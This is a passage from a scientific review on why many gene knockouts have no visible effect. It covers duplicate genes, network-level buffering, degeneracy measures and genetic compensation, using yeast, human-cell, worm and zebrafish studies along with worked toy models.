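Most duplicates have disappeared, and many of the survivors no longer buffer each other. Li and colleagues found that 88% of the small-scale duplicates without a negative interaction were ancient. They also found ten buffering pairs young enough for their ages to be estimated from their DNA. The older pairs buffered more weakly, as would be expected if mutations steadily eroded the overlap, but the sample is small. A substantial minority of duplicates have kept their overlap. Dean and colleagues found lasting overlap in pairs from the genome duplication, and Tischler, Lehner and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial RNA interference in Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that many duplicates in a roundworm can stay redundant for more than 80 million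 years.

In 1997 Nowak, Boerlijst, Cooke and Maynard Smith worked out when selection would preserve redundancy, and Krakauer and Nowak summarize the conditions. Two equally good copies cannot both last. The one that mutates more often disappears, or, if their mutation rates are equal, one is lost by chance. Both can last if one copy does the job slightly better but also mutates more often. Selection then favors the better copy while mutation keeps breaking it, and these effects can balance.

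Overlap can also survive because one of the genes has a second job. Suppose gene A does job 1, and gene B does job 2 but can also do job 1 slightly less well. Selection removes mutations that destroy B, because the organism needs job 2. B can therefore lose its backup role only through mutations that impair job 1 but leave job 2 intact. If such mutations are rarer than those that break A, the backup can last indefinitely. This would be likely if both jobs relied on the same part of the protein. The model matches the pattern Ihmels and colleagues found, in which paralogs share some work but also do separate work.

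In another of the models, the spare copy earns its keep because genes sometimes fail without mutating. A cell may have an intact gene and still make too little working product through an accident of development. If this happens to A in a fraction $\delta$ of individuals, B is useful in that fraction, and selection can maintain B as long as mutation breaks it less often than that. With $n$ identical copies, the last one matters only when the other $n-1$ all fail together. If the failures are independent, that happens with probability $\delta^{n-1}$, which must exceed the mutation rate $u$. The condition is therefore

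$$n < 1+\frac{\ln u}{\ln \delta}.$$

If $u$ is one in ten million and $\delta$ is one in a hundred, selection could maintain four copies but not five. The condition is easy to meet in theory, but testing it for a real gene would require counting rare failures in individual cells. The spare copies would also be useless if a single cause disabled all the copies at once.

The need for a combined dose is a simpler explanation. If an organism benefits from more of a product than one gene can supply, selection will keep both copies. In one variant, the output of both copies declines after a duplication until together they produce what the original gene did, and after that the cell needs both. Ihmels and colleagues found that paralogs with abundant proteins tend to be active at the same times, as this explanation predicts, and many of Dean's redundant pairs encode parts of the ribosome. But if dose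 is the reason a pair survives, losing one copy must do some harm, even if a growth test isn't sensitive enough to detect it. The knockout would then show no effect both because the gene has a paralog and because the test is insensitive.

### Paralogs in human cells

Shen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans*, used CRISPR to disrupt the genes in 678 pairs of human paralogs, individually and together. They chose pairs of known age and origin, and designed the guides to distinguish between genes with very similar sequences. They ran the experiment in HCT116, a colon cancer line, and GM12878, a closer-to-normal line derived from white blood cells. In 42 pairs (6.2%), losing both genes harmed growth more than expected in at least one line. Of these, 12 showed the effect in both lines, 11 only in HCT116, and 19 only in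 GM12878.

To find out whether such results hold more widely, Shen and colleagues combined their screen with three earlier ones into a "Union" dataset of 2,168 pairs. They analyzed a fourth earlier screen, by Ito and colleagues, separately because it was larger and included more distantly related paralogs. The five screens covered 19 cell lines. They classed a pair as core if it had a negative interaction in more than half of the lines tested, or more than 40% in the Ito data. Pairs with a negative interaction in fewer lines were conditional, and pairs with none were non-interacting.

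| Dataset | Pairs | Core | Conditional | Non-interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 2,168 | 99 (4.6%) | 111 (5.1%) | 1,958 (90.3%) |
| Ito | 4,859 | 120 (2.5%) | 566 (11.6%) | 4,173 (85.9%) |

The core group is mixed, because a pair could also qualify by appearing on a list of 386 pairs that earlier single-gene screens had predicted to buffer each other. The conditional group probably includes some errors, because each added cell line adds another chance of a false positive. As the number of lines rose from one to ten, the share of pairs with an interaction in at least one line grew from 2–5% to 10–14%, though some of that growth must reflect real differences between cells.

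In a typical cell line, 3.6% of paralog pairs had a negative interaction, about twice the 1.7% that other studies found for random pairs of human genes. Shen and colleagues cite about 30% for yeast and 11% for worms. They attribute the gap partly to differences in method and partly to biology. Human paralogs often specialize in different tissues. In the Ito data, pairs that appeared specialized in this way interacted less often (1.5–2.1%) than pairs that appeared redundant (5.0%).

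Gene family size also complicates the comparison. Dean and colleagues studied only families with exactly two members, whereas about half of the Ito pairs came from larger ones. If three paralogs can do the same job, deleting two may have no effect because the third still does it. A pair can also lack an interaction because cultured cells don't need its function. The low human figures therefore show that few paired genes are each other's only backup for growth in culture. They don't show how many provide backup within larger families or in the body.

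Shen and colleagues looked for indirect signs of backup in the body. Core pairs were more likely than others to be active together before birth. In the Union data, 46.5% of core pairs were significantly coordinated in at least one organ, as were 30.0% in the Ito data. Core genes that were active together also tended to appear less often on lists of disease genes, but only one of these comparisons was statistically significant. The best example is *ROCK1* and *ROCK2*, the only core pair coordinated in all seven organs examined. Mouse experiments have shown that each partly compensates for the loss of the other, but losing both kills the embryo.

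The team also checked whether tumors that had lost copies of one paralog had increased the activity of the other. This was more common in core pairs than in other pairs, but in the Union data the rate was not clearly above chance. The mechanism is known in at least one case. The *RPL22* protein causes the cell to break down the messenger RNA of its paralog *RPL22L1*, so losing *RPL22* allows *RPL22L1* to increase. Unlike the mechanism Kafri proposed, this one doesn't require raw material to build up.

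The age of a duplication made little difference to whether a pair was core. In nearly every age group, about 2% of the Ito pairs were core, and more than 60% of the core pairs arose over 445 million years ago, before jawed vertebrates diversified. The youngest pairs should buffer best if mutation simply eroded backup over time, but Shen and colleagues suggest that many young duplicates were never complete copies. Among the youngest pairs, found only in primates, 48 of 186 matched along their full length, and the newer copy tended to be less active and to work in fewer tissues.

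One type of young duplicate, a retrogene copied from the X chromosome to another chromosome, was more often part of a core pair. A retrogene arises when a cell turns messenger RNA back into DNA and inserts it elsewhere in the genome. Cells silence the X chromosome while they make sperm, so the copy can take over from the original during that time. In the combined data, only 22 pairs were of this type. Three of them (13.6%) were core, compared with none of the other retrogene pairs.

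Rohde, Demirtas and colleagues (2025), in *BaCoN (Balanced Correlation Network) improves prediction of gene buffering*, agree that the vast majority of human paralogs do not buffer each other. But when they searched about 147 million gene pairs in 1,019 cancer cell lines for likely buffering pairs, in which cells depended more on one gene when the other was less active, 71 of the top 100 pairs were paralogs. That figure may be too high, because the team had used the number of paralogs on the list as one test of whether its method worked. Still, the two findings are consistent, and a paralog is one of the first places to look for a backup even though most paralogs are not one.

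### Paralogs that depend on each other

Some paralogs make a cell more fragile. Kwon, in *Duplicated Genes May Reduce Resilience in Yeast*, reports a 2017 study by Diss and colleagues in which the loss of one yeast paralog caused the other to fail. Greco, Zapata and colleagues (2025) report in *PARPAL* that this dependency is common when the two proteins physically bind. If each protein needs the other to function, a cell that loses one gene loses the function of both.

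PARPAL is a database of microscope images showing the location and amount of 164 yeast proteins in the cell, with and without their paralogs. Some proteins appear to compensate for a missing paralog. Cue4 tripled in amount when its paralog was missing, and Gga1 moved to the part of the cell where its paralog normally works. Others appear to depend on their paralogs. Apt1 fell by about a third without Apt2, and Apt2 fell by about a quarter without Apt1. Faa1 and Faa4 show both patterns, since Faa1 more than doubled without Faa4, while Faa4 fell by about a fifth without Faa1. The images do not measure growth, so they can't show whether an increase was enough to replace the missing protein or whether a decrease did any harm.

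Dependency between duplicate genes can also hide their relationship in a double knockout. If deleting one gene already disables both, deleting the second adds little damage, so the pair shows no negative interaction. The two genes then appear to have unrelated functions, even if their proteins work together.

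## The view that other parts of the network take over

In nearly half of the cases that Ihmels and colleagues examined, yeast coped with the loss of a gene that never had a paralog. Paralogs cannot explain these cases. A third view is that many different parts of the cell adjust to make up for such a loss, even though no other gene does the same job. Biologists call this distributed robustness.

In *Robustness and evolution*, Félix and Wagner (2008) illustrate this view with the vulva of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the organ through which it lays eggs. The vulva develops from a row of six cells, three of which normally become vulval tissue. A neighboring cell releases a growth factor, and a chain of proteins inside the six cells passes the signal on. Other proteins weaken the signal. GAP-1 inhibits Ras, a protein partway along the chain, while SLI-1 promotes the breakdown of the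 receptor at the start of the chain. Worms that lack only one of these two proteins develop a normal pattern of vulval cells, but in worms that lack both, too many cells become vulval tissue.

GAP-1 and SLI-1 act on different proteins at different steps, so they are not spare copies of each other. Félix and Wagner infer that the number of vulval cells stays at three over a wide range of signal strengths. Losing one of the two proteins strengthens the signal but leaves it within that range, while losing both pushes it outside. The same range would explain why worms with only one working copy of the growth-factor gene also develop normally.

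### Wagner's case against spare copies

In 2000 the evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner used yeast data to ask whether duplicate genes or interactions among unrelated genes do more to protect yeast from mutations. He reasoned that if duplicates do more, losing a gene should cause less harm the more similar the gene is to its copy. Wagner did not find this pattern and concluded that interactions among unrelated genes are the major cause of robustness to mutations.

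A correlation can be missing from a data set for other reasons. When Wagner wrote, the published part of the yeast deletion collection covered only about a third of the genes, so he could have missed a moderate correlation. Sequence similarity is also a rough guide to backup, since two near-identical proteins can't replace each other if the cell makes them at different times. Gu and colleagues later had growth measurements for nearly all the single-gene deletions, and *Generating robustness* (Weitzman, 2003) reports that they found compensation more often when the two sequences were more alike.

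In a 2005 review, Wagner made the weaker claim that distributed robustness is "equally or more important" than gene redundancy. He relied on large-scale deletion studies and on evidence that duplicates tend to diverge in function. The second point is reasonable, because a duplicate that has taken on a different function can no longer fill in for the original. But the double-deletion studies found that many duplicates have kept part of their functional overlap for tens of millions of years. Félix and Wagner acknowledge that the relative importance of the two causes is debated.

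Much of the argument for distributed robustness is by elimination. If a gene has no duplicate and its loss does no harm, something other than a duplicate must explain the result. The rest of the network could be compensating, but the cell may also not have needed the gene under the test conditions. Direct support for distributed robustness requires evidence that other parts of the network actually take over when the gene is lost.

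Wagner and Wright (2007), in *Alternative routes and mutational robustness in complex regulatory networks*, examined two large networks in which genes regulate other genes and 15 networks that carry signals through the cell. They found that a regulator can usually influence a distant target through several different chains of intermediates. If a mutation breaks one chain, the signal might still arrive through another. Maps of these chains are one kind of evidence that other parts of the network take over, but they do not show whether the remaining chains are strong enough to do so.

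### Calculating whether a detour is enough

Researchers can use flux balance analysis to estimate the capacity of a detour in metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into new cell material. The flux of a reaction is the amount of material it converts per unit of time. The method calculates the set of fluxes that would let the cell grow fastest.

The researcher begins with a list of the known reactions and the molecules that each one consumes and produces. The next step is to assume that the amount of each molecule inside the cell is steady, so the cell must use up each molecule as fast as it makes it. Let $v_j$ be the flux of reaction $j$, and let $S_{ij}$ be the number of molecules of type $i$ that the reaction produces each time it runs, with a negative number if it consumes them. The balance is then

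$$\sum_j S_{ij}v_j=0 \quad \text{for every molecule } i.$$

Each reaction also has a capacity limit, $0\le v_j\le c_j$. The limits on food uptake represent the medium. To simulate a knockout, the researcher sets $c_j$ to zero for every reaction that depends on the missing enzyme.

Many sets of fluxes usually satisfy these conditions. To choose among them, the method treats growth as an extra reaction that consumes amino acids, fats and other building blocks in the proportions a new cell needs. It then finds the fluxes that make this reaction run as fast as possible. Because the conditions are linear, a computer can do this quickly even for a network of a thousand reactions.

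A small example shows how knocking out a gene can have no effect even when the cell has no spare copy of it. Suppose a cell has plenty of nutrient A and needs molecule B to grow. Enzyme 1 turns A directly into B and can make up to 10 units. Enzyme 2 turns A into an intermediate, C, which enzyme 3 turns into B, and this longer route can make up to 6 units. The cell needs 8 units of B to grow at its full rate, which is limited by a shortage of another nutrient.

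The balance for C requires $v_2=v_3$, because everything that enzyme 2 produces must pass through enzyme 3. The balance for B requires the growth reaction to consume $v_1+v_3$. Growth as a fraction of the full rate is therefore $(v_1+v_3)/8$, up to a maximum of 1.

The intact cell can make 16 units of B and needs only 8. If it loses enzyme 2 or enzyme 3, the longer route stops, but enzyme 1 can supply all 8 units and growth is normal. If it loses enzyme 1, the longer route supplies only 6 units and growth falls to $6/8=0.75$. If it loses both routes, it stops growing. Losing enzyme 2 or enzyme 3 alone therefore has no effect on growth, even though neither of the other two enzymes carries out the same reaction.

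The result depends on how much B the cell needs:

| Units of B for full growth | Intact cell | Without enzyme 1 | Without enzyme 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Each single-gene knockout looks harmless at a demand of 5 but slows growth at 12. A geneticist who tested the network only at the lower demand would conclude that it compensates for any loss. One who then tested the same network at the higher demand would say that the first test had left out the conditions that matter.

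Normal growth in this example also does not establish that the network compensated for the loss of enzyme 2. At a demand of 8, the longer route in the intact cell could carry any amount from 0 to 6 units, with enzyme 1 supplying the rest. If it carried nothing, deleting enzyme 2 would change nothing, just as deleting a spore-making gene changes nothing in rich medium. If it carried 6 units, the flux through enzyme 1 would have to rise from 2 to 8. Growth would be normal either way, but the network would have compensated only if the longer route had been in use. Distinguishing these cases in real yeast requires calculating which reactions are idle, as Papp and colleagues did, or measuring the fluxes, as Blank and colleagues did.

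Flux balance analysis can overstate how well cells cope, because it calculates the maximum growth the network allows. A real cell may not make enough of enzyme 1 to use the detour fully, and it may not divide its resources in the way that maximizes growth. The method is also of little use for genes outside metabolism, such as those that control cell division.

Metabolism can absorb a partial loss without any detour. Félix and Wagner note that reactions are often insensitive to the amount of enzyme present. In a simple model of a pathway with $n$ steps, the flux is proportional to

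$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{e_1}+\frac{1}{e_2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{e_n}},$$

where $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the activities of the enzymes. If there are ten equally active enzymes and the cell loses half of one, the flux falls by only 9%. This helps to explain why yeast with one copy of a gene instead of two usually grows normally. It does not explain why a complete knockout would have no effect, because the flux in this model falls to zero if any enzyme disappears.

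### Overlap without copies

Edelman and Gally (2001) define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different parts to do the same job or produce the same output, and argue that it occurs throughout biology. The parts do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. In biology the word does not imply decay. A standard example, which *Brain's Best Kept Secret* also uses, is the genetic code, in which several three-letter sequences specify the same amino acid.

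Redundancy, in contrast, means that two or more parts do the same job, so any one of them can be lost. Identical histone genes come close to this, but many of the other paralogs that Ihmels and colleagues studied are degenerate. The two routes in the toy network would be degenerate if the cell also used C for something else.

Authors differ on whether degeneracy and distributed robustness are the same thing. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* lists "distributed robustness" as another name for degeneracy. The terms are more useful if kept separate, since degeneracy is a relation between parts and distributed robustness is a system's tolerance of losing one. Degenerate parts can produce distributed robustness, but they don't always. For example, an alternative pathway that carries only a tenth of what the cell needs would do little to protect it.

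### Measuring degeneracy and redundancy

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed measures of both properties in 1999. They considered a system $X$ of $n$ parts that together affect an output $O$. An experimenter changes some of the parts at random, holds the rest steady, and measures, in bits, how much information the output gives about the changes. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

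For any group of parts $Y$ that the experimenter changes, the amount revealed is the mutual information

$$I(Y;O)=H(Y)+H(O)-H(Y,O).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the state of the parts, $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the output, and $H(Y,O)$ is the uncertainty about both together. If the output is independent of $Y$, then $H(Y,O)$ equals $H(Y) + H(O)$ and the mutual information is zero.

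The redundancy of the system is

$$R=\sum_{j=1}^{n}I(X_j;O)-I(X;O),$$

where $X_j$ is a single part, changed alone, and $I(X;O)$ is the information when the experimenter changes all the parts at once. $R$ is zero when each part has its own separate effect on the output. It is positive when the individual effects add up to more than the joint effect, which happens when they overlap.

The degeneracy of the system is

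$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\left\langle I(X^k;O)\right\rangle-\frac{k}{n}I(X;O)\right].$$

$X^k$ is a group of $k$ parts, and the angle brackets mean an average over all groups of that size. If the parts have separate effects, a group containing a third of them accounts on average for a third of the total information, and $D$ is zero. $D$ is positive when groups influence the output more than in proportion to their size.

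A staircase light with a switch at the bottom and another at the top behaves like a system of two identical copies. Either switch changes the lamp, and if one jams, the other still works. If an experimenter sets either switch at random and leaves the other alone, the lamp's state gives 1 bit of information about the setting. If the experimenter sets both at random, the lamp still has only two states, so it can give only 1 bit. Therefore $R=1+1-1=1$, and $D=(1-\tfrac{1}{2})+(1-1)=\tfrac{1}{2}$.

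Now suppose each end of the staircase has a panel with two switches, one for the shared lamp and one for a lamp that only that panel controls. Each panel alone can reveal 2 bits. Together they control three lamps, which can reveal 3 bits. Therefore $R=2+2-3=1$, and $D=(2-\tfrac{3}{2})+(3-3)=\tfrac{1}{2}$.

The measures give identical copies and partly overlapping parts the same scores. For any system of two parts, the formula for $D$ reduces to $R/2$, so $D$ cannot distinguish two such systems that have the same $R$. The two staircases do differ in their total information, $I(X;O)$, so dividing $R$ by it would separate them, giving 1 for the copies and one-third for the panels.

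With three or more parts, the ratio of $D$ to $R$ can vary. If three switches control one lamp, $R=2$ and $D=1$, so the ratio is one-half. If three panels control three lamps, with each pair of panels sharing one lamp, a single panel provides 2 bits, and any two or all three provide 3. Here $R=3$ and $D=2$, so the ratio is two-thirds. Geneticists usually study backup by deleting genes in pairs, the only case in which $D$ and $R$ give the same information. Larger systems are hard to measure in full, because even 20 parts form more than a million possible groups.

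Tononi and colleagues applied their measures to simulated networks of neurons. Whitacre's 2010 review, *Degeneracy*, reports that whenever they increased degeneracy, the networks also became much more complex, in the sense of combining specialized parts with coordinated activity. Complexity was low both when the neurons fired independently and when they all fired together. These simulations do not show that degeneracy protects a living cell from losing a gene.

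### Different circuits with the same output

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed how much a circuit's parts can differ while its output stays the same. They built computer models of the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Three neurons together act as the pacemaker and inhibit two kinds of follower neurons, so the groups fire in a fixed order. The researchers varied the strengths of the connections and the properties of the neurons' ion channels, the pores that let electric charge through the cell membrane.

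Models with very different settings produced nearly the same rhythm. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* presents two of them as an illustration of degeneracy, and adds that recordings from real animals show the same rhythm despite differences in the underlying circuits. A strong connection in one place can offset a weak one elsewhere, so no single connection needs an exact value.

The models compare separate circuits, each with its own settings, so they do not show that one circuit would keep its rhythm if it suddenly lost a connection. A weak connection may be harmless in a circuit whose other settings suit it, but harmful in one whose settings don't. Similarly, Félix and Wagner describe related species of worm as forming the same vulval pattern by different means, but an individual worm cannot necessarily switch from one to another. Destroying the cell that releases the growth factor has no effect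 on the pattern in *Mesorhabditis*, but disrupts it in *C. elegans*.

### Genes that steady the whole cell

Some genes protect against many disturbances but cannot do the work of any particular missing gene. The best-known example is the gene for Hsp90. Hsp90 is a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins reach and keep their working shapes. In 1998 Rutherford and Lindquist reported that fruit flies with impaired Hsp90 developed various deformities. The type of deformity depended on the fly's other genes. The flies had apparently been carrying genetic differences whose effects stayed hidden as long as Hsp90 worked.

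Levy and Siegal (2008), in *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, review this work and a similar finding in the plant *Arabidopsis*. A gene product that keeps variation hidden in this way is called a phenotypic capacitor, after the electrical component that stores and releases charge. The team looked for other capacitors in yeast, using microscope images of 4,718 knockout strains. With about 200 cells per strain and 220 measurements of features such as cell size and bud angle, they could measure how much cells of the same strain differed. These cells shared the same genes and grew in the same medium, so nearly all the differences should have come from chance events inside the cells or tiny differences in their surroundings.

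The spread of a trait often depends on its average, so Levy and Siegal calculated how far each strain's spread exceeded the value expected from its average. They reduced the 220 measurements to 70 that were not near-duplicates and scored each strain on the 35 in which it varied most. They then shuffled the data to see what scores chance would produce, and estimated that 333 of the 502 highest-scoring genes were real capacitors and the rest were false positives.

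To check the result, the team took new measurements of 50 of the highest-scoring strains and 50 controls, using knockouts that had gone through at most about 50 generations. The high-scoring group again varied more. One exception was the strain without *RAD27*, a gene whose loss greatly raises the mutation rate. Cells in the older version of that strain had probably differed because they had accumulated different mutations.

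Many of the capacitors help to maintain DNA, control the cell cycle or respond to stress. They tend to be hubs, whose proteins bind to more partners than those of other non-essential genes, and they are synthetically lethal with many other genes. Yet deleting one usually does not slow growth severely, so a strain can grow almost normally on average while its cells have become much less uniform. An ordinary growth test would not detect this change.

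Plech, Tomala and colleagues found a more general buffer, the cell's energy supply. In *Power provides protection* (2017), they treated 15 yeast strains from diverse environments with a chemical that causes random mutations. The strains acquired similar numbers of mutations, but some lost much less of their growth rate than others. The strains that lost the least had more active genes for respiration and grew better on ethanol, which yeast can use only by respiring.

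The team then tested whether energy was the cause. A chemical that blocks respiration often harmed mutated cells more than unmutated ones. The team also increased the amount of cytochrome c, a protein yeast needs for respiration, in 311 mutants. Their average growth rate rose from 0.1668 to 0.1699, while unmutated yeast showed no significant change. The mutations had lowered average growth by about 0.037, so the extra protein restored roughly 8% of the loss. The effect appears real but small, and increasing one protein may not raise the energy supply by much.

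Hsp90 and a good energy supply probably help cells with damaged proteins more than cells with missing ones. A chaperone such as Hsp90 may help a misshapen protein work, but it has nothing to fold if a knockout has removed the protein. It can still help by keeping other proteins working well enough for an alternative pathway to compensate. Evidence that a gene buffers ordinary mutations is therefore only indirect evidence about why some knockouts have no effect.

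### Why the backup has not decayed

A fully redundant copy of a gene tends to decay, which is why *The extensive and condition-dependent nature of epistasis among whole-genome duplicates in yeast* calls complete redundancy between paralogs "evolutionarily unfavorable." Backup by unrelated genes should also tend to decay if it is useful only when another gene has broken.

Selection for a buffer against mutations would be weak, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a buffering gene prevents a 10% loss of growth whenever another gene fails. If mutation has broken that other gene in one cell in a million, the buffer's average benefit is $0.1\times10^{-6}=10^{-7}$ per generation. Mutation would break the buffer itself about as often, at the rate of $10^{-7}$ per division used in the earlier examples, so selection could hardly keep it intact. A hub that protected against the loss of 300 different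 genes would have a larger benefit, $3\times10^{-5}$. But if heat caused the original failure in one generation out of a hundred, the benefit of buffering it would be $10^{-3}$, more than 30 times that of the hub.

Félix and Wagner draw the same conclusion from theoretical work. Robustness evolves readily only against frequent disturbances, and unless mutation rates are high, random fluctuations and environmental changes are much more common than mutations. Tolerance of gene loss could then be a by-product of selection for robustness to those fluctuations and changes.

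In the toy network, both routes can persist without selection for backup. A cell that sometimes needs 12 units of B benefits from having both, so selection will preserve them. When the cell needs only 8, it can lose the longer route without slowing down. Selection protects degenerate parts from decay in the same way, because each has its own function. The objection is therefore strongest against perfect spare copies and weakest against the kind of overlap that distributed robustness relies on.

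Félix and Wagner also consider the possibility of "robustness for free." There may be so many ways to build a working organism that a typical mutation leads from one working design to another. Levy and Siegal mention a related idea, that networks inevitably suppress some variation because they contain thresholds. A gene that switches on only above a certain signal strength is unaffected by small changes below it, whatever their cause. Some biologists have proposed that selection favors capacitors because they let a species store variation and release it when conditions change, but Levy and Siegal report that this idea generally meets with great skepticism.

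### Whether the same genes buffer both kinds of change

The by-product explanation can be tested if the cell uses the same machinery to cope with mutations and with changes in its surroundings. The biologist Conrad Waddington suggested something like this in the 1940s, reasoning that both act through the same processes in the organism. Félix and Wagner give the example of an environmental change that makes a protein break down faster. The cell ends up with too little of the protein, much as it would if a mutation had reduced the gene's activity. A mechanism that evolved to cope with the environmental change would also cope with the mutation.

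*Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* (Lehner, 2010) tested the idea across 4,656 yeast deletions. For each strain, Lehner used data from Hillenmeyer and colleagues to count the conditions in which it grew poorly. He also counted how often a second mutation killed or sickened it. A strain that did badly on both counts had lost a gene that helped the cell cope with both environmental and genetic change. The two counts had a rank correlation of 0.39. Many of the conditions involved drugs, which can block a protein and so mimic a deletion, but the correlation was still 0.34 when Lehner excluded all conditions involving small molecules.

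A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, but errors in the data would make it lower than the true figure. Two studies of sensitivity to environmental conditions had a correlation of only 0.39 with each other, and two studies of sensitivity to second mutations had a correlation of 0.41. The four correlations between one kind of study and the other ranged from 0.27 to 0.37. If random error accounted for all the disagreement between studies of the same kind, the standard correction would raise these four correlations to between about 0.7 and 0.9. That correction is probably too large, because studies of the same kind also differed in what they tested.

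Lehner found weaker correlations, mostly around 0.2, with Levy and Siegal's measure of variation among identical cells. They still support the idea that some genes protect against random fluctuations as well as mutations and environmental change.

The by-product explanation predicts this correlation, but other explanations do too, so the correlation does not establish how the buffering evolved. A strain that is already sick may do badly under any additional stress, whether a new medium or a second mutation. This fits VanderSluis and colleagues' finding that strains with poor growth on standard medium also tended to have more condition-specific defects. A gene with many jobs could also produce the same pattern without having evolved as a buffer.

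In *Simple biological controllers drive the evolution of soft modes*, Russo, Husain and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why the same machinery would handle such different problems. A yeast cell faces shortages of many nutrients, as well as heat, salt and poisons, but it doesn't have a separate control system for each. Glucose, amino acids, nitrogen and salt stress all affect the level of one small molecule, cAMP, which adjusts much of the cell's activity. This raises the question of how a controller that tracks a single quantity can correct so many kinds of disturbance.

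They answer that the cell evolves a soft mode, a direction in which it gives way easily and recovers slowly. The cell's state can be treated as a point that a disturbance pushes away from its normal position. The displacement in each direction equals the push divided by the stiffness. If the stiffness is 1 in the soft direction and 10 in the other, heat that pushes with a strength of 1 in both directions displaces the cell by 1 and 0.1. A mutation that pushes with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 displaces it by 0.6 and 0.08. The soft mode helps because both disturbances move the cell almost entirely along it, even though they push in different directions.

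A controller that detects and reverses movement in that one direction would leave displacements of 0.1 and 0.08, removing about 90% of the first disturbance and 87% of the second. It would work the same way whether heat or a mutation was the cause. If the cell were equally stiff in both directions, the same controller would remove only 29% of the displacement from heat, and even less if there were many directions instead of two.

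Russo and colleagues simulated the evolution of gene networks in changing environments. When the network had a simple controller that tracked one quantity, a soft mode evolved. When the controller tracked 30 quantities, the network kept responding to disturbances in many different ways. A simple controller selected solely for coping with environmental change also buffered mutations, but only if the network had a pronounced soft mode.

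They then looked for the same link in yeast, using the colony sizes of double knockouts, and of single knockouts grown in 14 environments. A gene counted as a buffer against a second knockout or an environment if losing the gene made that disturbance's effect significantly worse than expected. Genes that buffered against six or seven environments were much more likely to buffer against knockouts of at least 300 other genes than were genes that buffered against only one or two environments. One of the 14 environments contained rapamycin, a drug that inhibits the growth regulator TOR. When they treated the drug as a partial loss of TOR, the results suggested that TOR buffers against more than 400 knockouts.

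This comparison accounts for the harm each knockout does alone, so a strain does not count as sensitive merely because it grows slowly. But a gene with many jobs could still score highly on both counts without being part of a simple controller. The theory also predicts that removing the controller should make the cell's responses to different stresses more alike, because every stress would then push the cell along the exposed soft mode. That effect is harder to explain by a gene having many jobs. Russo and colleagues report support for the prediction in measurements of gene activity from yeast strains in which a drug could switch off a chosen signaling protein, and they propose further experiments to test it.

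The simulated mutations were small changes in how strongly genes affect one another, and the mathematics assumes that disturbances are small. A knockout removes a gene entirely, which may be too large a disturbance for the approximation to hold. It may also remove something that no controller can restore, such as the only enzyme that makes an essential molecule. The theory gives a good reason to expect one system to buffer many kinds of damage, but whether it can buffer a particular knockout depends on what the missing gene did.

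## The view that the cell responds to the loss

Geneticists have often found that knocking out a zebrafish gene does less harm than knocking it down, even though a knockdown leaves some of the gene's product in place. The usual knockdown tool in zebrafish is the morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that sticks to a gene's messenger RNA and stops the cell from using it to make protein. In *Reverse Genetic Screening Reveals Poor Correlation between Morpholino-Induced and Mutant Phenotypes*, Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015) disrupted more than 20 zebrafish genes. Only a small proportion of the mutations caused defects in embryos, and the results matched poorly with those from morpholinos.

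One explanation is that morpholinos harm embryos in ways unrelated to the target gene. The other is that a mutation triggers a protective response and a knockdown does not. If the second is right, some knockouts have no effect because of how the geneticist disabled the gene.

### Healthy mutants and sick knockdowns

*Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) tested these explanations on *egfl7*, a gene active in the cells that line blood vessels. Knockdowns in zebrafish, frogs and human cells had caused severe defects in blood vessel formation, but mice without the gene looked normal.

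The team deleted four DNA letters from the zebrafish gene *egfl7*. Cells read messenger RNA three letters at a time, so losing four shifts every later group. This creates an early stop signal that shortens the protein from 277 amino acids to 77. Fewer than 5% of the mutants had bleeding in the brain. Otherwise their blood vessels looked normal, and they grew into fertile adults. Embryos injected with a morpholino against *egfl7* had severe vascular defects, even though they still made about a fifth of the usual amount of the protein.

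To check for side effects, the researchers measured the activity of *p53*, a gene that morpholinos often switch on by accident. Doses of 2 or 4 nanograms raised it, but 1 nanogram did not. They then injected 1 nanogram into the offspring of parents that each carried one mutated copy of *egfl7*. A quarter of such offspring are mutants with no working copy. If the morpholino caused the defects through some other gene, the mutants should have been as vulnerable as their siblings, and about eight of the 32 embryos with vascular defects should have been mutants. Only three were. At half the dose, one of the 42 affected embryos was a mutant, compared with eight of the ten that looked normal. Most of the harm therefore came from the loss of Egfl7 protein, and the mutants had some protection against that loss.

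A second knockdown method, CRISPR interference, caused similar defects. In this method, an inactive version of the CRISPR enzyme sits on a gene and blocks the cell from copying it into messenger RNA. It lowered *egfl7* messenger RNA by about 60%. Two such different methods are unlikely to share the same side effect.

The team compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only Emilin3a differed significantly, and it was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. Messenger RNA from two related genes, *emilin3b* and *emilin2a*, had also increased. None of the three genes became more active after either kind of knockdown. Emilin proteins share a functional region with Egfl7. Injecting emilin messenger RNA prevented circulation defects in a significant proportion of the morpholino-treated embryos, so more emilin can make up for at least part of the loss of Egfl7.

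*Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* tested whether zebrafish without the gene *bag3* stay healthy because a related gene compensates. These mutants made much more of a related protein, Bag2. Knocking down Bag2 had no effect on normal embryos but gave the mutants severe heart and muscle defects. Knocking down Bag3 made normal embryos ill even though they already have some Bag2, so the usual amount is apparently not enough to make up for the loss of Bag3.

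### How a faulty message activates related genes

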